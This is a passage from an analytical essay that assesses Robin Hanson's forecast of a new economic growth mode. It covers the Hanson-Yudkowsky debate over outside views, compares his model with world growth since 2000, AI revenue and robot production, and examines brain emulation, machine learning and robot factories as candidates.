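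Hanson makes his forecast conditional on faster modes being possible, and acknowledges that the economy may instead be approaching fundamental limits. He wrote in his May 2000 summary that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century. The version that Karnofsky quotes in Cold Takes has the weaker wording "could see".

Hanson later quantified his doubt in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange, most of which took place in 2008. Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the sequence didn't continue, and Hanson gave that outcome a probability of about a quarter to a half.

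One way to estimate such a probability from the record is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial, as the table shows (author's calculations).

| One trial is | Trials | Transitions | Probability of a new transition |
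|---|---|---|---|
| a completed economic mode | 2 | 2 | 75%, with no date |
| a completed mode, including brains | 3 | 3 | 80%, with no date |
| a doubling of world product | 26 | 2 | 11% in the next doubling, 51% in the next seven |
| a major innovation that Hanson names | 14 | 2 | 19% for the next such innovation |
| a century since 10,000 BC | 120 | 2 | 2.5% in the next century |
| a century since two million BC | 20,000 | 2 | 0.015% in the next century |

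The estimates of 75% and 80% are the least informative. In Hanson's model, a mode ends only when a faster one replaces it, so every completed mode counts as a success. If the economy had reached its limits in the industrial mode, that mode would appear in the record as still running rather than as a failure.

Counting centuries has the opposite fault, because it gives a century with a few thousand hominids the same weight as one with billions of people. But Hanson suggests that attempts to find a new mode increase with the size of the economy. If each attempt had the same chance of success, the next transition should probably have come already, because the economy of 2000 took only about two and a half years to produce as much as foragers did over their whole era, about 1.3 trillion subsistence incomes (author's calculation). New modes must therefore become harder to find as the economy grows.

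Counting doublings roughly allows for this and fits the idea that each mode has a threshold of scale. At 15 years each, seven doublings take about a century, so the estimate of 51% supports Hanson's view that a transition within a century is a serious possibility. The estimate assumes the chance of a transition per doubling stays the same, which two transitions can't confirm, and it doesn't indicate how fast the new mode would grow.

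The selection of cases is also a problem. Hanson identified the modes in retrospect, by looking for lasting changes in growth. The 14 innovations in the table are farming, industry and 12 inventions that he names as having made no lasting change to growth. A longer list of such inventions would lower the 19% estimate.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that tools often help people improve other tools, but he counted no more than three bursts of such mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed world growth. His example of a burst that fell short was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. A randomly chosen promising technology probably won't start a new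 growth mode, even if some technology eventually does.

### The dispute over reference classes

These calculations all rely on the assumption that past transitions are evidence about the next one. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then wrote for the same blog, began to argue about that assumption in June 2008.

*Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson 2008) took the terms "inside view" and "outside view" from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A forecaster taking an inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan and the obstacles to it, while one taking an outside view uses statistics from similar cases. Hanson argued that people rely too much on inside views because they forget how quickly errors add up when they reason about details. Almost everything written about a future "singularity" took an inside view, so he offered an outside view based on the speed-ups that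 came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

He used the same cases to forecast who would benefit. The first adopters' advantage over everyone else had shrunk with each new mode, partly because people had become better at sharing information. He therefore expected only moderate inequality in the next transition, and did not expect a single AI to take over the world from a basement. He also warned that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, as they had for the dotcom economy.

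Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View's Domain*, replied with a dialogue in which a character called Plato argues that death is to life as sleep is to waking, so souls must survive death and return. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight itself. When Plato accuses him of making excuses to avoid the outside view, Phaecrinon answers that Kahneman studied cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin. One year's Christmas shopping is a good guide to the next year's, but not to how long a textbook will take to write. Calling several very different things "cyclical processes" doesn't make them random samples from a single population.

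Phaecrinon adds that people who choose different reference classes have no way to settle their dispute, while people who disagree about causes can eventually test their claims. Engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon without statistics on earlier Moon landings, because they understood the parts. He concedes that an inside view of something poorly understood is very uncertain, and that sometimes neither inside views nor reference classes work.

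In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson (2008) denied claiming that his outside view was the best one or that it should override every inside view. Any statistical analysis requires choosing which cases to include, which variables describe them and what kind of model to apply. Greater uncertainty makes these choices harder, but it also makes inside views harder, since they require choosing a few factors to consider and judging how likely each of their values is. He saw no general reason to prefer inside views when little is known.

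Yudkowsky's most effective argument was that Hanson's method gives the same forecast whatever the next innovation is. If it were a series of drugs that each raised intelligence by five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years. But if it were an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and rewrote its own code, he thought growth would not be limited to one doubling a month. Hanson's forecast must therefore be far too fast for the drugs and far too slow for the AI.

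Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He was unsure which innovations would bring which growth rates, and he did not claim that the rate would be the same whichever came next. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also implies a much wider forecast. Someone who thinks the next mode might double the economy in years or in hours, depending on its cause, shouldn't be very confident that the doubling time will fall between a week and a month.

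The two also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had a better alternative. Yudkowsky explained history through "optimization", the search for rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection and human thought both do this, but neither has yet done much to redesign the search process itself. He thought that an AI able to redesign its own mind would break with everything since the first self-copying molecules.

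Hanson tried to test this account against the record. He reasoned that if changes to the search process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three speed-ups seem similar in size. Yudkowsky's examples of changes to the search process included writing and science. Hanson doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

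Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of how fast a search makes progress. In his example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more food, so there would be fewer wolves once it had replaced the old kind. He called Hanson's series of growth modes "pure phenomenology", a description of what happened without an explanation. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he should have other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky said he needed a close fit to data only for exact predictions, such as a doubling time, not for broad ones, such as whether growth would speed up.

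When the debate resumed in November, he concentrated on causes. He argued that a trend can reverse even when the system behind it hardly changes, as house prices did after a long rise, and that extending a trend is riskier still when its cause is about to change. Computer chips improved at a steady pace partly because human engineers think at a certain speed, so he saw no reason to expect the same pace from minds that run a million times faster. He asked Hanson why the past transitions had happened, why they were similar and whether the same causes were still at work.

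Hanson argued in his defence that all reasoning about new things relies on abstractions, which ignore some details to compare different things. A hammer's colour doesn't affect how hard it hits, but it matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Hanson took his abstractions from research on innovation and economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own. He also doubted that the ability to rewrite a mind would matter as much as Yudkowsky thought, because an AI could have full access to its own code without knowing which changes would help.

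That is a good reason to use growth economics, but it doesn't answer the question about causes. Hanson's thresholds could explain why a faster mode can't begin until the economy is larger, but not why the new mode should be 150 times faster rather than five times. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against the forecast of a doubling time in weeks than against the claim that growth could speed up again, which he believed himself.

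Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, later called this problem "reference class tennis". Another blogger had dismissed the singularity by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had supposedly ever come true, while Hanson had classed it with growth transitions and reached almost the opposite conclusion.

Yudkowsky had already set a stricter standard in a mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, where he described taking an outside view as looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. Hanson has only three speed-ups, far fewer than that standard requires. With a dozen as similar to one another as his three, the 95% interval would narrow to about 100- to 320-fold (author's calculation). But the standard also rules out statistical forecasts of almost any rare event, and Hanson's complaint that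 the alternative produced no numbers still applies.

### What weaker claims the record can support

Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a particular pattern in their timing or speed. He describes Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess at what would happen if they did follow one, and he still finds it reasonable as a guess.

Karnofsky uses the history mainly to answer a possible objection, that AI capable of transforming the economy would break a pattern of constant growth, so anyone who predicts it soon needs exceptionally strong evidence. He replies that growth has not been constant over the long run, whether it accelerated smoothly or in separate modes. He thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if it had to rely on modes alone. His reply depends only on the fact that growth has sped up before, so it avoids the problems of small samples and doubtful brain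 data.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, similarly argues that without a good understanding of why growth rose in the past, it would be strange to rule out another rise. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that it will keep growing at about that rate. Over the past 10,000 years, however, the growth rate of world product has risen greatly. Davidson gives some weight to both trends, with more weight on the recent one for the near future and more on the long one for distant dates.

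Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year, at which the economy doubles every 2.6 years (author's calculation). That is far slower than the next growth mode Hanson forecasts, so it is easier to defend. But one cannot derive a specific probability from the argument, and because the causes of growth are poorly understood, growth could also slow. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible.

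He also shows how a simple extrapolation leads to a forecast of explosive growth. In the series he uses, yearly growth of world product first exceeded 0.03% in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been shorter by the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s (author's calculation). It did not, and growth has slowed since the 1960s. The long history of acceleration is therefore a reason to keep explosive growth open as a possibility, but extrapolating from it has already given a wrong date.

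In the most recent survey Davidson found, the economists who made long-range forecasts were far more cautious. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Davidson discounts this somewhat because the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, saw growth data only for the 20th century, and weren't asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

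The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees with Karnofsky about who has to provide strong evidence. He argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of extremely fast growth start with a low probability, so their supporters need many excellent reasons rather than a few suggestive ones. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He distinguishes this claim from weaker economic ones, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration, so only some of his argument applies to Hanson.

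The disagreement is smaller if one separates whether growth will speed up again from how much it will speed up. World growth has risen substantially before, so another rise isn't an extraordinary claim. But it is extraordinary to claim a doubling time of two weeks, because no economy has ever grown at anything like that rate and the estimate depends on three figures.

Thorstad also warns that rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection he cites has it flattening out at around 11 billion by 2100, rather than heading for infinity as on von Foerster's curve. This example counts most directly against hyperbolic curves, since Hanson's model doesn't require growth to keep accelerating within a mode. But it also shows that a long acceleration can end for a reason that isn't visible in earlier data, and a sequence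 of modes could end in the same way.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014 only because huge increases in labour and capital offset an 18-fold fall in the field's research productivity. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Hanson's explanation of steady growth within a mode already allows for this effect. Falling research productivity slows growth only when research effort doesn't rise fast enough to make up for it.

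## World growth since 2000 as a test of the model

Hanson's refit to data up to 1900 was a weak test of the model because he already knew how the 20th century had turned out. Growth since May 2000, when he published his parameters, is a fairer test. The CES version underpredicted 20th-century growth by about half a percentage point a year in the refit (author's calculation), but it greatly overpredicts growth since 2000.

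### Growth from 2000 to 2026

With the May 2000 parameters, the doubling time in the CES version falls from about 14 years in 2000 to 12.5 years in 2020, and world product grows 2.9-fold over those 20 years. In the sum of exponentials, the doubling time stays close to 15 years and world product grows 2.5-fold (author's calculations). Actual world product about doubled, adjusted for price differences between countries as in DeLong's series. Growth was slower at market exchange rates, and the most recent doubling in the World Bank's data took 24 years, from 1997 to 2021.

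The pandemic explains little of the gap. It reduced output in 2020 by a few per cent, while the CES prediction was 43% too high. DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods explains more, because Hanson's data include it and official statistics don't. The allowance adds about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. If new goods have mattered as much since 2000 as they did before, world product grew about 2.3-fold from 2000 to 2020. The sum-of-exponentials prediction is then 8% too high, and the CES prediction 25% too high (author's calculations).

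The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). War in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, but even the 2025 figure is still well below what either formula implies.

| | Growth from 2000 to 2020 | Growth in 2026 |
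|---|---|---|
| CES combination | 2.9-fold | 5.9% |
| Sum of four exponentials | 2.5-fold | 4.7% |
| Official figures plus DeLong's allowance | 2.3-fold | 3.8% |
| Official figures | about 2-fold | 3.1% (IMF forecast) |

The first three rows are the author's calculations.

The growth rate can only rise in both formulas, but growth has slowed. With DeLong's allowance, world product doubled every 15 years between 1950 and 2000 and about every 17 years between 2000 and 2020. Moving the CES crossover date from 2020 to 2060, the date Hanson got from the data up to 1900, would match growth since 2000. But the curve would double only every 21 years between 1950 and 2000, far too slowly to match the post-war boom (author's calculations).

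This result counts most against the 6.3-year doubling time that the CES version predicts for industry. The economy has moved further from that figure since Finney questioned it in 2000. Every forecast of a next mode that doubles in a week or two starts from 6.3 years. If industry's doubling time is really about 20 years, the next mode would double in about four weeks if the speed-up from hunting to farming is repeated, or about five months if the one from farming to industry is. The longer doubling time also moves the forecast date from 2067 to around 2170, if industry's own curve still has to double 7.6 times from 2020, as farming's did while it was the largest (author's calculations).

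The sum of exponentials has done better on both the 20th century and the years since, but its forecast of the next doubling time is much vaguer.

### A slowdown over three doublings

The philosopher Magnus Vinding takes the slowdown as weak evidence that the fastest growth is already in the past. World growth averaged over 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s, although the economy had doubled roughly three times since 1960. In DeLong's estimates, Vinding finds that growth had always been clearly faster after three doublings, as it was after the roughly three doublings between 600 BC and 1715. He calls the recent decline unprecedented. Because Hanson's case for a new mode also extrapolates from past growth, Vinding thinks it should have taken this decline into account.

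The claim is less secure for the farming era. In Kremer's series, world population doubled slightly more than three times between 1000 BC and 1500, but it grew more slowly in the last five hundred years than in the first thousand. It grew faster in the 15th century alone than in either of those spans, so the comparison depends on the number of years averaged (author's calculations).

Three doublings are also a short time in Hanson's model. The economy doubled 7.6 times in the farming era at what he treats as a single steady rate, so it could easily double three times without growth speeding up. A fall of about two-fifths in the growth rate is harder to reconcile with steady growth. Slower population growth accounts for part of the fall, but income per person has also grown more slowly in the richest countries.

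Karnofsky agreed with Vinding in an online exchange that the slowdown matters. It was one reason he thought past trends made transformative AI plausible but didn't strongly imply it, and he needed separate arguments about AI to put its chance this century somewhat above one half. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected growth to take off at least 20 to 40 years later than in Roodman's hyperbolic model, where the median date is 2047. The commenter reasoned that rapid acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, and that there had been about 40 years of relative stagnation.

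A defender of the growth-mode forecast can answer that a new mode would barely affect total growth until shortly before it took over. In Hanson's illustration of a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, growth in the year before the change becomes noticeable is less than 0.4% above its previous rate, so 6% growth would rise to about 6.02%. This answers Vinding well, but it doesn't support the CES version's claim that the industrial mode itself is still speeding up. It also means that slow total growth, however long it lasts, can't refute the forecast of a new mode, so a better test has to examine parts of the economy.

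### AI and robots as a possible new sector

Hanson argues that a new growth mode starts as a small sector that already grows at roughly the new rate. AI is the obvious candidate for such a sector in 2026.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which extrapolates its current revenue to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion (The Business Times, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to a single source cited by Reuters (2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Together, the two companies' annualised revenue is about $105 billion, slightly less than 0.1% of a world product of roughly $120 trillion (author's calculation).

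Their revenue would have to double about ten more times to equal today's world product. At OpenAI's recent pace of one doubling every eight months or so, that would take nearly seven years. But revenue overstates the companies' share of world product, which counts only value added. The chips, electricity and rented computers that an AI developer pays for are other companies' output. If only a quarter of revenue is value added, matching today's world product would take two more doublings, or about 16 more months (author's calculations). Leaving out other developers, such as Google, understates the sector's share.

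Spending on computing is larger but grows more slowly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is about 0.6% of world product, and at that rate it doubles every 15 months (author's calculation). The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, named investment in AI infrastructure among the main reasons world growth remains near 3% (quoted in KBC, *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*). But the four companies' spending is several times the two developers' revenue, so it depends heavily on money earned or borrowed elsewhere, whereas a new growth mode would have to pay for its own expansion.

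The amount of computing is a poor marker of a new growth mode. In 2000, Hanson thought it suggestive that computer hardware had been improving for decades, doubling every one to two years. The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but world growth slowed during the last 50 years of that period. Computing's share of the economy stays the same when its price falls as fast as its quantity grows.

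Robots are another candidate. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research organisation Epoch AI estimate robot production by type. They base their doubling times on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
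| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

Humanoids are the smallest category and the fastest growing, but Denain and Rivière warn that it is much easier to go from a few hundred humanoids to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since they can't yet do much useful work. The figures for four-legged robots are more reliable because companies buy them for inspection and security.

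Hanson cautions that nearly all fast-growing processes eventually slow down, and production of robotic arms already has. Factories were making close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, and despite renewed growth in China in the 2010s, production now takes eight years to double. Growth in humanoid production could soon slow too. Humanoids need precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. The entire present supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Production would reach that level after five more doublings, or two and a half years at the current rate (author's calculation). Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, which would raise the limit, but once humanoid production reaches it, production can grow only as fast as the supply of reducers.

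None of these measures is growing as fast as Hanson's mode would. If the sector's rate indicates the future rate of the whole economy, the economy would double every eight months, which is far slower than every two weeks and closer to the five months that results from a 20-year industrial doubling time. These figures don't rule out a faster mode that hasn't started yet. A business producing $1 million a year and doubling every 2.3 weeks would match today's world product in about 14 months (author's calculation), so a new mode might not be visible until a year or two before it reached that size.

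An eight-month mode would be easier to detect. If AI revenue kept doubling every eight months and all of it were value added, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to world growth in the year from mid-2028. If only half were value added, it would add that much eight months later (author's calculations). World growth should therefore be clearly faster in the statistics for 2029 and 2030 unless AI revenue growth has slowed.

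### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Nordhaus looked for early signs of much faster growth in American data, mostly from before 2016. He defined a "singularity" as the time when growth passes 20% a year. In his main model, the economy uses labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Output then grows at a weighted average of two rates:

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

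Here α is capital's share of income, and effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. How α changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100% as computers improve, and growth keeps accelerating because some of the output is invested in more capital. If it is below 1, the share falls towards zero and better computers eventually make almost no difference. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth exceeded the range of Nordhaus's chart after about 70 years.

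Hanson's CES formula has the same structure. Its power a corresponds to an elasticity of 1/(1 − a), so his value of 0.094 for industry means an elasticity of 1.10, while Nordhaus's elasticity of 1.25 would mean a power of 0.2 (author's calculations). The numbers can't be compared directly because Hanson's modes aren't labour and capital. They still show how small a difference matters, because Nordhaus found that the measured elasticity between labour and capital can't be reliably distinguished from 1.

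| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growing ever faster | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains showing up in other industries | Negative |

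The dates come from extending trends in a straight line. In the simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share of income reached 80%. The actual share had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. But in Nordhaus's model the share rises faster as capital growth speeds up, so if the model is right, the share would reach 80% sooner than that (author's inference). Nordhaus published the article in a journal in 2021 and still concluded that the singularity was not near.

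He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly becoming cheaper. Using data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, he found that these goods' share of spending fell slightly over time. This slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but it helps explain why rapid progress in computing did not speed up the whole economy.

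Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the exercise with 12 indicators, updated monthly. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and reported no decisive evidence overall. Growth in output, total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) and output per hour were all neutral. An earlier edition gave the same ratings, except that it rated real interest rates neutral instead of mild.

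The lab compares each indicator with simulations based on its history up to 2019. An indicator counts as strong evidence if it falls in the top 5% of simulated outcomes, and as mild evidence if it falls in the next 15%. If the 12 indicators were independent and only fluctuated as simulated, two or three would be expected to reach one of those levels by chance (author's calculation). Six did, but the simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator can count as evidence just by continuing an old trend. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue old trends and show no recent break.

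The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus had counted a falling ratio as evidence against an acceleration, but the lab expects the ratio to fall eventually if each unit of capital produces ever more. The lab instead tracks the share of a product's price that goes to capital rather than labour across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make more machines without human workers. In electronics, the share has stayed flat or fallen slightly.

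Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, was more optimistic in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. Revised official figures had cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. He argued that the country was leaving the phase in which companies invest in AI without yet seeing much return. Five months later, his lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth. Hanson noted in 2000 that some people similarly attributed a small rise in American growth to a "new industrial revolution". From 2000 to 2014, total factor productivity in the United States grew by only 1.0% a year.

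## Candidate technologies for a next mode

The growth record consists of totals, so it doesn't show which technology could start the next mode. Hanson looks for one by asking what an innovation must do to speed up a whole economy. It has to affect a large share of all costs and enable a feedback loop strong enough to change the growth rate.

### Tests for a candidate

The cost test follows from diminishing returns. Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of an advanced economy, so even a huge advance in one of them would barely change the total. He rejects radical nanotechnology, which would build objects molecule by molecule, for the same reason. It would lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, but manufacturing accounts for less than 10% of US GDP. Wages make up about two-thirds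 of all income in rich countries. Much of the remaining third also pays for labour indirectly, since company profits largely reflect the earlier efforts of entrepreneurs. An innovation that could replace human labour would therefore affect almost the whole economy.

To start a new mode, an innovation must make further growth easier as well as reduce a large share of costs. If an input that accounts for a share s of all costs becomes free and nothing else changes, the same spending buys 1/(1 − s) times as much, and growth then returns to its old rate. With a share of 10%, output rises by about 11%, or just over two years' growth at a doubling time of 15 years. With a share of two-thirds, output triples, which is about 24 years' growth (author's calculations).

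Hanson suggests in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that a new mode begins when something unblocks a feedback loop. Such loops are easy to think of. Dense cities innovate more, and some innovations allow taller buildings, which make cities denser. Tutorial videos teach people skills, including how to make better tutorial videos. If growth depends on thousands of factors, there are millions of possible loops, yet Hanson counts at most five large jumps in growth, even including animal brains and genomes. A plausible story about a loop is therefore very weak evidence that it will start a new mode.

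The cost test is hard to apply because cost shares change. An observer in 1700 might have ruled out machinery, since most of the world's income then came from land and farm work. In Hanson's own account, a new mode starts in a tiny sector. The relevant share is the share of costs that a technology could eventually affect, which today's statistics don't measure.

### Brain emulation

Hanson's own candidate is brain emulation. Engineers would scan one person's brain in enough detail to identify the position and type of every part of every neuron, including the synapses through which neurons signal to each other. They would also need a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A computer would then run these models together, connected as in the scan. If the scan and models were accurate enough, the emulation would respond as the original brain would, even if nobody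 understood how that brain thinks. Hanson supposed that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and its millionth copy thousands or less.

The expected cost of scanning a brain has fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost and time needed to map all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain and their connections. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) estimates that the same job would take about five years and cost $100 million.

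That estimate rests on three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, which lets them use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein labels that give each neuron a distinct colour. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A mouse brain is around half a cubic centimetre, so checking one at that rate would still take about seven million hours (author's calculation). The coloured labels would have to make most of this checking unnecessary, or much of it would have to run in parallel.

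A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain. At the same cost per neuron as for a mouse brain, mapping a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion, a sixth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 (author's calculation). The cost alone would not rule out such a map, but Asimov Press warns that the methods may be hard to scale up.

So far, researchers have complete maps only of much smaller brains. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announces a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a whole fruit fly brain to a virtual body, which then produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* explains that Eon based its brain model on a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and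 colleagues and had not released the new part, the connection to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although Asimov Press estimates that mapping one would alone take about five.

Larger simulations exist, but they do not copy a particular brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute, an American research organisation, built the model from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general.

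| Simulation | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm University network | 2004 | 8 million | 4 billion |
| Blue Brain, part of a rat's cortex | 2006 | 10,000 | 30 million |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 2025 | nearly 10 million | 26 billion |
| Eon's fruit fly | 2026 | over 125,000 | 50 million |

In 2008, Hanson cited the two older simulations as signs of progress. The largest network in the table has only slightly more neurons than the 2004 network, but more than six times as many synapses.

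The main objection to emulation is that a wiring map is not enough, because it doesn't fully show how strongly each connection responds or how it changes as the brain learns. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* reports that as the maps grow, so does the evidence that understanding a brain takes much more than mapping it. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, but they still can't use it to reproduce everything the worm does. Hanson expected the models of neuron parts to take longer than scanners or computers, but saw no reason why the remaining types should be harder to model than those already finished. The experience with the worm suggests he was too optimistic.

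A Stanford project announced in November 2026 takes another approach: training a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. Doubts remain about whether the project is feasible or would be useful, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Forecasters expect a true emulation to take longer. Asimov Press expects the first human brain to run on a computer in the next few decades, and *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives 2064 as researcher Anders Sandberg's median date.

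### AI built by machine learning

In machine learning, developers adjust a program's internal settings until it performs well on very many examples, so they don't need to copy a brain or write down what it knows. In 2008 Hanson considered several alternatives to emulation, including a general theory of intelligence and Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that its staff had entered mostly by hand over 23 years. He thought none of them was likely to produce advanced machine intelligence soon.

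Machine learning has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the results of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but expecting their six-month forecasts to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

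If such systems could do nearly all paid work, they would easily pass the cost test. The main objection concerns the work they can't do. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks complement each other, so the ones that people still perform slowly limit total output until machines can do everything. For example, if machines do 90% of the work in a factory and people do the last 10%, output per worker can rise at most tenfold (author's calculation).

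Jones, an economist on leave from Stanford, expects this to delay the effects of AI but not prevent them. He thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Anthropic approached him about a job after he finished the paper, and he has worked there since the end of June 2026.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to these bottlenecks. Coey's example is a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Moll and Imas point out that even the economic model from Anthropic, an AI developer, reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

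### Self-replicating robot factories

Much paid work is physical, so AI or emulations would need robots to replace most workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how this might happen once AI has taken over most mental work.

At first, AI would direct human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and giving advice as they work. In Forethought's rough estimate, more productive workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers who moved to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold, but the gain would happen only once.

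For growth to continue, robots would have to do the manual work, including the work of making robots. A network of factories could make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that the network could build another like it without any single robot having to copy itself. Each new factory would help to build more factories, the kind of feedback loop that Hanson's second test requires. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because today's tools and workplaces are designed for human bodies, but Forethought expects more specialised machines to replace them.

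This route depends on physical processes that are hard to speed up. A factory typically takes one to two years to build, and building it much faster costs far more. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Humanoid production is growing faster, but from a very low base. Robots also still depend on people to build and run the factories that make them.

### Molecular nanotechnology and engineered organisms

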